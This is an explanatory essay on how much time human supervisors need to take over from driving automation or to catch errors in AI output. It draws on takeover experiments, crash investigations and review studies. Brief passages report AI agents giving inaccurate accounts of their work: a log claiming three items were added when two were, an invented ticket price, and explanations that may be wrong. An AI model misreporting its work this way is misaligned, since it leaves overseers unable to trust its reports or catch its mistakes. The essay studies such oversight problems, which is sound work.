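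Drivers take longer to resume control when they are under no time pressure. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers to take over in non-critical situations, like those that might arise when a car is due to leave a motorway. The drivers either monitored the automation or read a newspaper, and they took significantly longer when reading. Their times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). In *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues reported that the median delay was 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer without time pressure than with it, depending on what the driver was doing.

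These figures show how long drivers took to resume control in the time they had, not how long they need. The driver who took 25.7 seconds could probably have been quicker in an emergency, and the 2.72-second average doesn't show that three seconds are enough.

The same caution applies to timing people who review AI output. A reviewer who spends five minutes on a report may have needed only one minute for a proper check, or may have needed 20 but had a queue to clear. To tell which, someone has to assess the review's quality as well as its length.

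### Steady control takes longer

A driver can brake within two seconds and still handle the takeover badly. To judge the quality of takeovers, Gold and colleagues had a second group drive the same route without automation and encounter the same accident. These drivers heard no alert, yet responded in roughly half the time because they already knew what was happening on the road.

They also avoided the accident more gently, with a lower peak acceleration from braking or swerving. The higher this acceleration, the closer the tyres are to losing their grip.

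| Time to the accident | After automation | Manual driving |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 6.81 m/s² | 2.89 m/s² |
| 7 s | 5.67 m/s² | 1.78 m/s² |

Drivers who had been using automation braked or swerved much harder with seven seconds to respond than manual drivers did with five. They started responding later but had more time left after their first input than the manual drivers, so the delay can't explain the whole difference. They were still working out where they were and what was around them.

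Few of the drivers taking over from automation looked over their shoulder before changing lanes. The middle lane was empty, but some of them could have crashed if a car had been in their blind spot. With five seconds to take over, three drivers made unnecessary full stops or swerved onto the hard shoulder.

Gold and colleagues conclude that drivers given less time to take over do so faster but generally worse. Their evidence that automation made driving rougher is stronger than their evidence that takeovers were better with seven seconds than with five. The difference in acceleration between the two automated groups was not statistically significant, and these groups had only 15 and 13 drivers after exclusions. The manual groups had five and eight drivers.

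The experiment also suggests that drivers often brake first to give themselves longer to decide when they lack the time or awareness to choose a lane. Braking on a motorway can endanger the vehicles behind. Pausing an AI agent also gives the overseer more time, usually with less risk, provided that the agent stops and has not already done harm.

Drivers still need time to settle after they take over. *Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014) tracked drivers for a minute after a simulated car handed back control on a motorway. The automation switched off every six minutes on one drive, and on another it did so when the driver had looked away from the centre of the road for ten seconds. All 37 people in the analysis had used the simulator and its automation before.

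For the first ten seconds or so, drivers made few steering corrections. Then they made many, and the car's position in its lane varied more. Steering became stable only after 35 to 40 seconds. Drivers also looked at the road more consistently when the handover came on schedule than when their own inattention had triggered it. After handovers triggered by inattention, their gaze remained erratic for up to 40 seconds.

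Merat and colleagues suggest 40 seconds as a comfortable transition time. This may overestimate the time a driver needs in an emergency. The drivers in their study took over on an ordinary stretch of motorway with no obstacle to avoid, so they may again have taken longer because they had the time.

A later simulator experiment, *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*, found a shorter settling time. It compared short, overlapping windows of the period after a takeover. Steering variability kept changing until the window that began at eight seconds, then levelled off. But skin conductance, which rises with stress and arousal, was still changing at 12 seconds. In the literature the paper reviews, takeover requests came an average of six seconds before the limit, which means many drivers would reach the hazard before they had settled down.

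Drivers also need time to recover situation awareness. *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017) is a laboratory study of this question. Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020) later reported that visually distracted drivers need about seven seconds to regain situation awareness. That is more than twice the average takeover time, which suggests that many drivers act before they fully understand the traffic around them.

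Drivers can often take over safely while knowing little about the situation, since stopping for an obstacle straight ahead requires much less knowledge than changing lanes. Overseeing an AI agent is similar. Someone who sees a program deleting files can stop it without understanding much, but has to know what the files were and what depended on them before deciding whether it should continue.

| What researchers measured | Typical result |
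|---|---|
| First deliberate braking or steering, or a button press | 2.72 s on average |
| Recovery of situation awareness after visual distraction | About 7 s |
| Steering variability levels off after an alert | About 8 s |
| Steering and gaze settle after a handover with no hazard | 35 to 40 s |

### How much time is enough

Since first inputs come so much earlier than steady control, a car that allowed only the average takeover time would leave its driver nothing for the manoeuvre. Liang and colleagues therefore divide the time budget into two parts:

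time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer

The takeover buffer is extra time that the designer adds to let the driver carry out the manoeuvre and to cover errors in the prediction. Liang and colleagues calculate an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds and an average buffer of 6.00 seconds from ten experiments that recommended a time budget and reported takeover times. By this estimate, drivers should have more than twice as much time after their first input as before it.

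Recommended time budgets range from 5 to 15 seconds. Many researchers use seven seconds for distracted drivers, partly because of the BMW experiment, but Gold and colleagues found that drivers had poor situation awareness even with that much time. Eriksson and Stanton also doubted that seven seconds would suit most drivers in real takeovers.

The recommendations depend heavily on which time budgets the researchers tested. In eight of the 11 experiments that Liang and colleagues list, the researchers recommended the longest budget they had tested or a longer one. An experiment that compares four seconds with seven can show that seven is better, but not whether ten would be better still. The six-second average buffer has the same weakness, because Liang and colleagues derived it from these recommendations.

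Two studies tried much longer time budgets. Wan and Wu tested six budgets from 3 to 60 seconds and considered 10 seconds acceptable when they weighed safety against efficiency. Yin and Pan found that older people preferred 45 seconds to 15. The findings differ but are compatible, because Wan and Wu's concerns how well people take over and Yin and Pan's concerns how they feel about it.

Liang and colleagues suggest that takeovers follow an upside-down U, improving as drivers get more time, up to a point, and then getting somewhat worse. A driver who receives a request long before anything seems wrong may lose interest or treat it as a false alarm. In the 2025 version of their review, they present the curve as a hypothesis that still needs testing, and they expect the decline to be mild and to level off. Their definition of performance includes comfort as well as safety, so a takeover past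 the peak may be more annoying without being more dangerous.

There is much stronger evidence that too little time harms takeovers than that too much does. Three seconds of warning leaves drivers hardly any time to steer around an obstacle, while 15 seconds might annoy them.

Longer budgets also require sensors with a longer range. At 120 km/h, a car covers about 233 metres in seven seconds, so its sensors have to detect the problem at least that far ahead. Liang and colleagues say current sensors can do this, but that longer budgets may require better ones, or warnings from other vehicles and roadside equipment.

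Tanshi and Söffker, whom Liang and colleagues cite, judged a seven-second takeover budget suitable between 100 and 130 km/h but too long at 80 km/h. A single fixed budget would therefore be wrong for many drivers and situations, and Liang and colleagues want cars to adjust it. A car might allow more time for someone holding a tablet in heavy traffic than for someone watching an empty road. To adjust the budget, it would have to predict how quickly a particular driver will respond before asking them to take over, and researchers are still working on making such predictions reliable.

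### How an average hides the late drivers

Most takeover times are around two or three seconds, but a few drivers take much longer. These drivers raise the average only slightly, although they are the most likely to crash. Zhang and colleagues found that takeover times tended to vary more in conditions where the average was longer, with a correlation of 0.82 between the mean and the standard deviation.

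An invented example shows how many drivers could be late. Assume that individual takeover times have a mean of 3 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.5, and that they follow a log-normal distribution. This means that the logarithms of the times follow the familiar bell curve, which gives the times themselves a long tail on the slow side. Two numbers, μ and σ, describe the bell curve of the logarithms:

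σ² = ln(1 + (1.5 ÷ 3)²) ≈ 0.223, so σ ≈ 0.472

μ = ln 3 − σ² ÷ 2 ≈ 0.987

For a seven-second budget, the next step is to see how far the logarithm of 7 lies above μ, measured in units of σ:

(ln 7 − 0.987) ÷ 0.472 ≈ 2.03

With a seven-second budget, about 2% of drivers would not have touched the brake or turned the wheel when time ran out, because about 2% of a bell curve lies more than 2.03 standard deviations above its centre. With a five-second budget, the cutoff falls to 1.32 standard deviations, and about 9% of drivers would be late.

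The average driver in this example responds in three of the seven seconds available, but in 1,000 takeovers, about 21 drivers would miss the seven-second limit. More would crash, because a driver who first brakes after 6.9 seconds has met the limit but has no time to avoid anything. If the manoeuvre takes another two seconds, the driver has to begin within five, and the share who are too late rises from 2% to 9%.

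| Time budget | No input in time | Too late if the manoeuvre takes 2 s |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 9.4% | 41% |
| 7 s | 2.1% | 9.4% |
| 10 s | 0.3% | 1.0% |

The example assumes that drivers respond at the same speed whatever the time budget. Real drivers hurry when they have less time, so the figures for five seconds are probably too pessimistic, especially the 41%. When drivers hurry, they also brake harder and glance over their shoulders less often.

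The figures for the longest budgets could easily be too optimistic, because they depend on the distribution of the slowest takeover times, where researchers have the fewest observations. If takeover times followed a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, only about 0.4% of drivers would miss the seven-second limit, a fifth as many as in the log-normal example. Researchers could rarely tell from an experiment with 30 participants which distribution was right. Neither distribution accounts for a driver who has fallen asleep and doesn't respond at all.

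## Whether drivers in real crashes lacked time or attention

Takeover experiments measure how fast people respond. Crash investigators can find out what happened when a driver didn't respond in time, because cars record their speed, braking and steering, and sometimes where the driver was looking. In most of the crashes that US investigators could time, the hazard was in view for at least a few seconds. Most drivers whose responses they could check did little or nothing until the last second. Some drivers would have had too little time even if they had been watching closely.

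### How long the hazard was in view

The largest set of measurements comes from *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), a report by the US road safety agency, NHTSA, on its investigation into Autopilot, Tesla's partial driving automation. The agency reviewed 956 crashes from 2018 to 2023 in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. Those 211 crashes killed 14 people. For 109 of them, NHTSA had enough data to work out how long before the impact an attentive driver could have seen the hazard.

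| Hazard in view before impact | Crashes | What an attentive driver could have done by braking |
|---|---|---|
| 10 s or more | 19 | Stopped with several seconds to spare |
| 5 to 10 s | 40 | Stopped |
| 2 to 5 s | 42 | Slowed down in most cases, but rarely stopped |
| Under 2 s | 8 | Nothing before the impact |

The last column is an estimate, not NHTSA's finding. It assumes a speed of 110 km/h, the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds and hard braking at 7 metres per second squared. A car that brakes steadily to a stop covers half the distance it would have covered at full speed, so the time budget has to be at least:

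time needed to stop = takeover time + speed ÷ (2 × deceleration)

At 110 km/h, or 30.6 metres per second, this comes to 2.72 + 2.18 = 4.9 seconds. Five seconds is a reasonable dividing line at motorway speed, and 59 of the 109 drivers (54%) had at least that long. A driver with four seconds would still hit the obstacle, but at about 71 km/h. A driver with less than two seconds could avoid the crash only with an unusually quick response, probably a swerve.

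NHTSA was also able to determine how drivers responded in 135 crashes. In 82% of them, the driver braked less than a second before the impact or not at all, and in 78% the driver steered that late or not at all. The agency doesn't break these figures down by how long the hazard was visible, so they don't show how many of the 59 drivers who had it in view for five seconds or more responded late.

Drivers could have their hands on the wheel without paying attention. Fortune (2022) reported on an earlier stage of the investigation, which began with crashes into emergency vehicles. Where video was available, drivers should have seen the emergency vehicle an average of eight seconds before impact. Many had their hands on the wheel, as Tesla required, but did nothing to avoid the crash. When NHTSA closed the investigation, it described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot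 and what the system could do.

Two other kinds of crash left drivers less time. In 53 of the crashes NHTSA analysed in detail, the car lost its grip, for example on a wet road, and generally left its lane almost at once. In another 55, the driver apparently turned the wheel hard enough to switch off the automatic steering without realising it, while the cruise control stayed on. In 43 of those, the car crashed within five seconds. NHTSA still attributes this second group mainly to inattention combined with Autopilot's design. An attentive driver would have noticed the car drifting and steered.

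### Failures without an alert

When partial automation fails, it often gives no alert. The car steers the wrong way or doesn't slow down, and the driver has to notice the error by watching the road. Takeover times measured from an alert leave out the time needed to notice the error, which can be longer than all the other steps if the driver is looking elsewhere.

In 2018, Walter Huang's Tesla was travelling at about 110 km/h in Mountain View, California, when it left its lane and hit a barrier. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reported on the crash in 2020. According to GlobalSpec's *Tesla crash*, the software lost the lane markings and followed other lines into the wedge of road between the motorway and a ramp. About 3.5 seconds before the crash, the car was near the middle of the wedge and the software was tracking the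 lines on both sides, one of them with high confidence. The software gave no collision warning, and neither it nor Huang braked.

A car can issue a takeover request only if its software detects a problem, and the software in Huang's car was treating the wedge as a lane. Huang had received three alerts on that trip, but they were reminders to put his hands on the wheel and came more than 15 minutes before the crash, according to ISHN's *Driver mystery behind Tesla crash*.

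Carmakers also accept some failures that give the driver no warning, in order to avoid false alarms. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026) examines two crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's partial automation, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on approved motorways. Above about 105 km/h, the cars' cruise control is designed not to respond to stationary vehicles, because at long range the sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car, and unnecessary sudden braking endangers the traffic behind. The owner's manual did not specifically mention this limit.

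When a car did react to the hazard, it usually reacted too late to help. In the crashes that Fortune described, Autopilot gave up control less than a second before impact on average. Consumer Reports says that in a 2018 crash in Culver City, California, Autopilot detected a stopped fire engine and displayed a warning 0.49 seconds before the car hit it. That is less than the fastest average takeover time for any group in the 129 takeover studies, which was 0.69 seconds.

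### Six seconds in Tempe

In one of the best-documented cases, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Uber was developing software to drive a fixed route without help, but the operator had to watch the road throughout, like a driver using partial automation. The NTSB reconstructed what happened from the car's logs and cameras.

| Time before impact | Automation | Operator |
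|---|---|---|
| 6 s | Drives at about 70 km/h | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 s | Detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 s | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and plans no emergency braking | Looking down |
| 1.2 s | Predicts a collision and holds back braking for one second, with no alert | Looking down |
| 1 s | Still holding back | Looks up |
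| 0.2 s | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 s | Disengages when the operator steers | Steers left |

The operator began steering about a second after she looked up, which is fast, but she had been looking down for the previous five seconds. According to her phone records, she was streaming a television show. Earlier in the trip, she had taken control three seconds after an alert that the automation was disengaging. If she had taken control three seconds after the car detected the pedestrian, she would have had 2.6 seconds left and could have stopped.

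This assumes that she could have seen the pedestrian as early as the radar did. NTSB investigators who visited the site at the same time of night found that visibility was considerably better than the car's video suggests. In the video, the pedestrian appears only about two seconds before impact, which would have left even an attentive operator little chance of stopping. The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the pedestrian or at least reduce the impact.

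Uber's design also wasted time by delaying braking for one second so that the software could check the hazard and plan another path, or the operator could take over. An operator who hadn't already seen the pedestrian could hardly have used that second, because the system didn't alert her when it began. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor assessment of safety risks as a contributing factor. She had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, and Uber rarely checked the recordings that would have shown this.

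### Twelve seconds in San Antonio

In February 2024, a Ford using BlueCruise hit a stationary Honda on a motorway in San Antonio, Texas, at 120 km/h, killing the Honda's driver. It was night, but the road was straight and lit, and the Honda was in clear view for about 12 seconds. An average takeover and a full stop from that speed take about 5.1 seconds. Moments earlier, another driver had avoided the Honda by changing lanes.

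The Ford alerted its driver to look at the road 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash, but the recovered data show no warning about the Honda. He said he had been following directions to a charging station, and in the last five seconds he looked mostly at the centre screen. The NTSB gives his total time looking ahead in those five seconds as at most 0.4 seconds in one passage and about one second in another. He neither braked nor steered, and he told police afterwards, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all."

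A glance may not be enough to detect a rare hazard. The NTSB cites a laboratory study in which people who briefly viewed driving scenes missed obvious hazards 57% of the time when only 1% of the scenes contained a hazard. Drivers also need a longer look to tell that a car ahead is stationary, because it is hard to distinguish from a moving one until it starts to look bigger.

Ford's monitoring system allowed this pattern of glances. It issued an alert after five seconds of looking away, but the timer reset whenever the driver looked ahead for 0.2 seconds. A driver who repeatedly looked away for just under five seconds and then glanced up could watch the road about 4% of the time and never receive an alert. The system classified the San Antonio driver as attentive in the last five seconds before the crash.

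### Crashes where attention might not have been enough

Eight days later, another Ford using BlueCruise killed two people in Philadelphia, where two cars had stopped in its lane at night. It was travelling at about 115 km/h through roadworks with a limit of 72 km/h. The shape of the road limited the driver's view to about 160 metres:

| Speed | Time in view | Time needed to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 115 km/h | 5.0 s | 5.0 s |
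| 72 km/h | 7.9 s | 4.2 s |

The time needed is again based on an average takeover and hard braking. At the speed the Ford was going, an attentive driver with a clear view would have had no time to spare. The Ford's driver may not have had a clear view for all five seconds, because another car was in front until it swerved around the stopped vehicles. The driver of that car then lost control and hit the barriers. Investigators couldn't tell when that car had moved out of the way, because the Ford recorded only the last two seconds in detail.

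The Ford driver was impaired by alcohol and probably using a phone. She seems to have held it in front of the windscreen, so the monitoring camera registered her as looking at the road. The NTSB concluded that she had an adequate opportunity to respond. Its analysis supports this conclusion best for someone driving at the speed limit. At her actual speed, a sober driver watching the road might still have hit the cars, though probably at a lower speed.

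In the Culver City crash, the vehicle ahead changed lanes, and the Tesla sped up from 34 km/h and hit the fire engine at 50 km/h. At an ordinary acceleration of 1.5 metres per second squared, speeding up would have taken about three seconds, barely enough for a quick driver to stop. But the driver said he didn't see the fire engine until after the crash, so he didn't use whatever time he had.

The known facts don't always show whether a driver lacked time or attention. In Delray Beach, Florida, in 2019, a Tesla drove under the trailer of a truck that was crossing the road. Consumer Reports' *Tesla Driver in Fatal March Crash Was Using Autopilot, NTSB Says* reports that the driver, Jeremy Banner, had switched on Autopilot ten seconds before the crash and that his hands were off the wheel for the last eight. Neither he nor the car tried to avoid the truck. These facts don't show where he was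 looking or how long the trailer had been in his way.

### The interventions nobody counted

Investigators study crashes, so they mostly see the supervisors who failed. Insurance Journal's *Safety Probe Finds Tesla Driver Killed in Crash Reported Prior Autopilot Problems* (2020) describes an exception. Data from earlier trips showed that the driver, Huang, had corrected the steering when Autopilot headed for the part of the road where he later crashed. Without the crash, those successful interventions would probably never have come to light.

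NHTSA's counts leave out the hazards that drivers avoided, which makes it hard to compare the two kinds of failure. Suppose drivers encountered 10,000 hazards that were visible for at least five seconds and hit 59 of them, and encountered ten that were visible for less than two seconds and hit eight. The crashes would match NHTSA's counts, with about seven times as many in the first group, but drivers would have avoided 99.4% of the hazards in the first group and only 20% in the second. The numbers of encounters are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. NHTSA's counts help explain why supervision failed in the crashes it studied, but they don't show how often supervision fails.

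The crash data probably also overrepresent drivers who did nothing. NHTSA notes that Tesla mostly receives data on crashes severe enough to set off airbags or similar devices, and that airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to US police. A driver who looks up late and brakes may have a minor collision that Tesla receives no data on. The figure of 82% for drivers who braked late or not at all may therefore be too high for Autopilot crashes as a whole.

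Tesla told Consumer Reports that drivers using Autopilot were safer than those driving without assistance. The NTSB cites a 2024 Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study that compared Nissan and BMW cars with partial automation to similar cars with only crash-avoidance features, and did not find a lower crash rate with partial automation. The study doesn't refute Tesla's claim, because it didn't include Teslas, and it can't show how many errors drivers caught.

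### What more time would have changed

More time would have helped the drivers who had less than two seconds, just as it would help a user watching when an AI agent emails a wrong invoice. The San Antonio driver didn't lack time, since he already had more than twice what he needed.

Even so, a much longer window can help people who look away, as long as they look back before it ends. The Tempe operator's longest look down on that trip lasted 26.5 seconds. If a hazard had stayed in view for 30 seconds, someone with her habits would have looked up at least once. Similarly, a user who opens the drafts folder every morning has a chance to catch a wrong invoice that stays there for three days, but could easily miss one that stays for an hour.

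An alert can bring back someone's attention, as it did earlier on the Tempe trip, but AI agents can also make mistakes without raising an alert. An agent may ask about a hotel bill that exceeds the company's limit, yet give no sign that it has misread a receipt. A permission prompt stops the agent whether or not anything is wrong, so it doesn't depend on the agent detecting its own mistake. But because prompts also appear for correct actions, they don't show the user which action is a mistake, and users tend to check less carefully as they see more prompts.

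## Whether a longer review catches more errors

People generally catch more of an AI system's errors when they have longer to review its output, provided they know enough to spot a mistake and use the time to look for one. In two experiments that varied the pace, people with more time accepted bad advice nearly 20 percentage points less often. But people can spend several minutes on a review and still miss the error, often because they checked a different part of the work.

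### Seconds per decision

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, asked 47 online workers to predict whether students would pass a class. They saw ten facts about each student, such as absences and past failures, and an AI prediction. They had practised on 15 students, and the researchers had told them the AI was 85% accurate. In the test they had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each of 36 students, and couldn't move on early.

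For eight of the students, the researchers reversed the AI's correct prediction. The only possible answers were pass and fail, so anyone who disagreed with the AI about these students was right. Participants disagreed 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. For the other students, they disagreed about 10% of the time however long they had, so the extra time didn't simply make them more likely to disagree in general.

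The size of the effect is uncertain. A straight line fitted to the results rises by 15 percentage points between 10 and 25 seconds, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.5 to 27 points.

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result with harder problems. In its second experiment, 316 people spent 20 minutes choosing medicines for imaginary sick aliens by applying rules to their symptoms. Two medicines worked for each alien, one better than the other. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, the second-best 20% and a wrong one 20%. Some participants saw a 60-second countdown for each alien but could continue after it reached zero. The rest saw no timer.

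| | Seconds per alien, no timer → timer | Bad advice followed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 86 → 44 | – | 66% → 51% |
| AI advice shown first | 76 → 41 | 41% → 59% | 77% → 74% |
| AI advice shown after a first answer | 79 → 55 | 36% → 44% | 79% → 76% |

"Bad advice" includes recommendations of the second-best medicine, which earned half a mark for accuracy. People who saw the advice first followed bad advice much more often under the timer, but their accuracy fell by only three points. The AI was usually right, so copying it was a quick way to get most answers right. People working alone had no advice to copy, and their accuracy fell by 15 points.

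An equation adapted from Rastogi and colleagues' model explains why catching more errors may do little for overall accuracy:

accuracy = a × r + (1 − a) × c

Here a is the share of the AI's answers that are right, r is the share of right answers that people accept, and c is the share of wrong answers that they correct. Suppose a is 95%, and more time raises c from 48% to 67%, as in the student experiment. Accuracy rises by 0.05 × 0.19, or just under one percentage point. If second-guessing also lowers r by one percentage point, the gain disappears.

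That calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious. Rejecting a correct invoice wastes a few minutes, but sending a client a wrong one may do far more harm, so a longer review can be worthwhile even if accuracy stays the same.

### A wait before the answer appears

In the student experiment, the AI's prediction was on the screen while people were thinking. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested making people wait for the prediction. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the ingredient to be replaced correctly 75% of the time.

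Some participants saw the AI's suggestion immediately. To make others think first, the researchers had them either wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, click a button to see it, or give their own answer before seeing it.

| | Suggestion shown at once | Designed to make people think first | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient chosen when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| AI's wrong ingredient chosen | 64% | 48% | – |
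| Right ingredient chosen, all questions | 56% | 57% | 42% |

The designs that made people think first more than tripled the share of wrong suggestions that people corrected, but hardly changed the overall score. The figures imply that when the AI was right, people chose the right ingredient less often with these designs (about 67% of the time) than without them (72%). The three designs didn't differ significantly from one another, and only one of them imposed a delay. The experiment therefore supports getting people to think before they see an answer, but is weaker evidence on whether they need 30 seconds to do it.

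People without the AI did better than those who had it on the questions the AI got wrong. Even after a pause, its suggestion drew some people away from an answer they could have found alone. Psychologists call this anchoring, which means that people start from the first answer they see and don't move far enough from it.

Time pressure seems to make people favor whichever answer came first, whether the AI's or their own. Swaroop and colleagues cite an experiment by Cao and others in which people answered before seeing the AI's advice. When they had less time to reconsider, they usually relied on the AI less.

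A delay may also change how much people trust the AI, whether or not they check its answer. Park, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy*, found that people were better at judging an algorithm's accuracy when it was slow, and suggested slowing down algorithms that help with important decisions, such as whether to grant parole. But Efendić and colleagues (2020), in *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions*, found that people trusted an algorithm less when it answered slowly. *Worth the Wait?* (2026), a review of this research, explains that people see prediction as easy for an algorithm, so they give it no credit for apparent effort.

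These findings are compatible, since a wait can give people time to form their own view and also make the machine look worse. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) found that delays changed how chatbot users rated the quality of answers that all came from the same model. If a delay only lowers trust, people will reject more of the AI's right answers along with the wrong ones.

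### Hours per thousand lines of code

Software engineers have studied review speed in tasks that take hours instead of seconds. In a code inspection, a team reads a program line by line looking for faults. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) summarises two studies, one by Basili and Perricone and one by Russell, that measured how many faulty lines teams found at different speeds. The table converts their results to a program of 1,000 lines.

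| Study | Lines per hour | Hours needed | Faulty lines found | Found per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basili and Perricone | 50 | 20 | 16 | 0.8 |
| | 150 | 6.7 | 12 | 1.8 |
| | 200 | 5 | 6 | 1.2 |
| Russell | 150 | 6.7 | 37 | 5.6 |
| | 450 | 2.2 | 15 | 6.8 |
| | 750 | 1.3 | 8 | 6.0 |

Slower teams found more faults in both studies, but how much an extra hour helped differed. Russell's teams found about six faulty lines an hour at every speed, so little of the extra time appeared to be wasted. In Basili and Perricone's study, slowing from 200 lines an hour to 150 took less than two extra hours and doubled the number of faults found. Slowing further to 50 lines an hour took another 13 hours and found only four more faults.

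Part of this relationship may exist because finding more faults makes a review longer. If a team spends five minutes discussing and recording each fault, 37 faults account for three of the 6.7 hours. A program full of mistakes would then slow its inspectors down even if their reading speed had no effect on what they found.

Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, tried to rule out such explanations. They analysed two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246, whose developers had reviewed their own work, and controlled for other influences, such as the developers' ability. Review speed still affected the share of faults removed. This is better evidence than a simple comparison of fast and slow reviews, although the researchers didn't assign the speeds.

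Some comparisons mix speed with other differences. *The Cost and Benefits of Static Analysis During Development* (2020) describes one organisation where programmers checked their own code at over 700 lines an hour and found 14% of the defects. Their colleagues then inspected it at slightly over 200 lines an hour and found 68% of the remaining defects. The colleagues worked more slowly, but they were also reviewing code they had not written.

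A second reader can catch errors the first one missed. *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008), a paper on spreadsheet errors, cites an analysis of more than 6,000 code inspections in which four-person teams found between 29% and 108% more errors than three-person teams, depending on how fast they worked. It also cites an experiment in which people who proofread faster found a smaller share of the spelling mistakes, so speed affects error detection outside code as well.

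Reviewers can read slowly without working for hours at a stretch. The spreadsheet-testing guide recommends stopping after two hours, before inspectors lose their diligence, and cites a report that inspectors found 72% more errors when they worked on smaller pieces. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, which comes from a vendor of review software, recommends reading fewer than 500 lines an hour and no more than 200 to 400 at a time. Someone with six hours for a review would probably do better to work two hours a day for three days than six hours in one afternoon.

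Careful inspection is also far slower than ordinary reading. *A literature survey of the quality economics of defect-detection techniques* (2016) puts the best rate at about one 300-word page an hour. At that rate, inspecting the 7,230 words that five agents exchanged over a trivia question would take about 24 hours, compared with half an hour to read them. A trivia question doesn't justify that much time, but the difference shows how little a reviewer checks by reading a log once.

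More time may not make up for a lack of expertise. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020) cites research by Porter and others in which reviewers' expertise best predicted how many defects they found, while changes to the review process made hardly any difference. Modern code reviewers also may not spend most of their time looking for faults. According to *The End of Code Review* (2026), their comments are mostly about style, small improvements and what the code's author intended, and one study at Microsoft concluded that reviews there did not find deep errors of logic. Doubling the time for such a review might just produce more comments about style.

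### Reviewing an agent's finished work

Reviewers can miss an agent's mistake even when they aren't rushing. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues gave 12 employees of a large technology company the finished work of an agent that answers questions by browsing the web. Each employee judged eight answers, half of them wrong. They could use the web themselves, and a timer turned red after five minutes.

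For half the answers, the employees saw the agent's ordinary log and screenshots. For the other half, they saw a redesigned version that also listed what a correct answer required and what the agent had assumed, with links to the relevant steps.

| | Ordinary log | Redesigned log |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time when they caught the error | 271 s | 230 s |
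| Average time when they missed it | 252 s | 234 s |
| Confidence after missing it, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The first row is derived from the published averages and does not itself appear in the published results. With the ordinary log, reviews that missed an error were only 19 seconds shorter than reviews that caught one. With the redesigned log, they were slightly longer. The redesign saved time but did not help people catch more errors, and it made them more confident when they were wrong.

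The experiment didn't vary the time limit, so it can't show whether participants would have caught more errors with another five minutes. It does show that the time spent on a review is a poor guide to whether it succeeded. Many participants checked the arithmetic, or whether the screenshots matched the text, and missed an error elsewhere. Similarly, Swaroop and colleagues cite a study in which people annotating clinical notes spent longer on the cases where the AI was wrong but were still less accurate on them.

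In an earlier study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them worked out the correct answer.

Others accepted wrong answers because the agent's steps looked reasonable, but a sensible plan can still include a made-up ticket price.

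Rereading also can't correct a false record. One agent recorded in its log that it had added three items to a food order, and the participant believed it, but the basket contained only two. The participant could have found the error in a few seconds by looking in the basket, but not by studying the log for an hour.

Extra time is more useful when the reviewer can compare the work with something independent, such as the original receipt, a fresh calculation or a test. But a test can catch only the errors it covers, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites research in which experienced developers assumed that code was correct because it had passed its tests.

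A reviewer who wasn't present while the agent worked also has to reconstruct what it was doing. Suppose this takes seven minutes. Extending the review from ten minutes to 20 then more than quadruples the time left for checking, from three minutes to 13. A short review may end before any real checking has begun, so a modest extension can help a great deal.

Some of the context may be impossible to recover. Passi and Singh note that the records often don't show why an agent chose a tool, relaxed a constraint or changed its strategy. The reviewer could ask the agent, but its explanation may be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect. In the fruit fly laboratory, even checking whether a leg was planted or swinging required a second file, because those labels are meaningful only while the fly is walking. A reviewer who didn't know that could miss that the labels covered the wrong moments,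 however long they studied the graph.

### Plans and permission prompts

People seem to review more carefully when they have more to consider and are under less pressure, based on figures from Anthropic. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's programming agent reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its permission prompts. Plans come before the work starts, whereas prompts interrupt it, often dozens of times.

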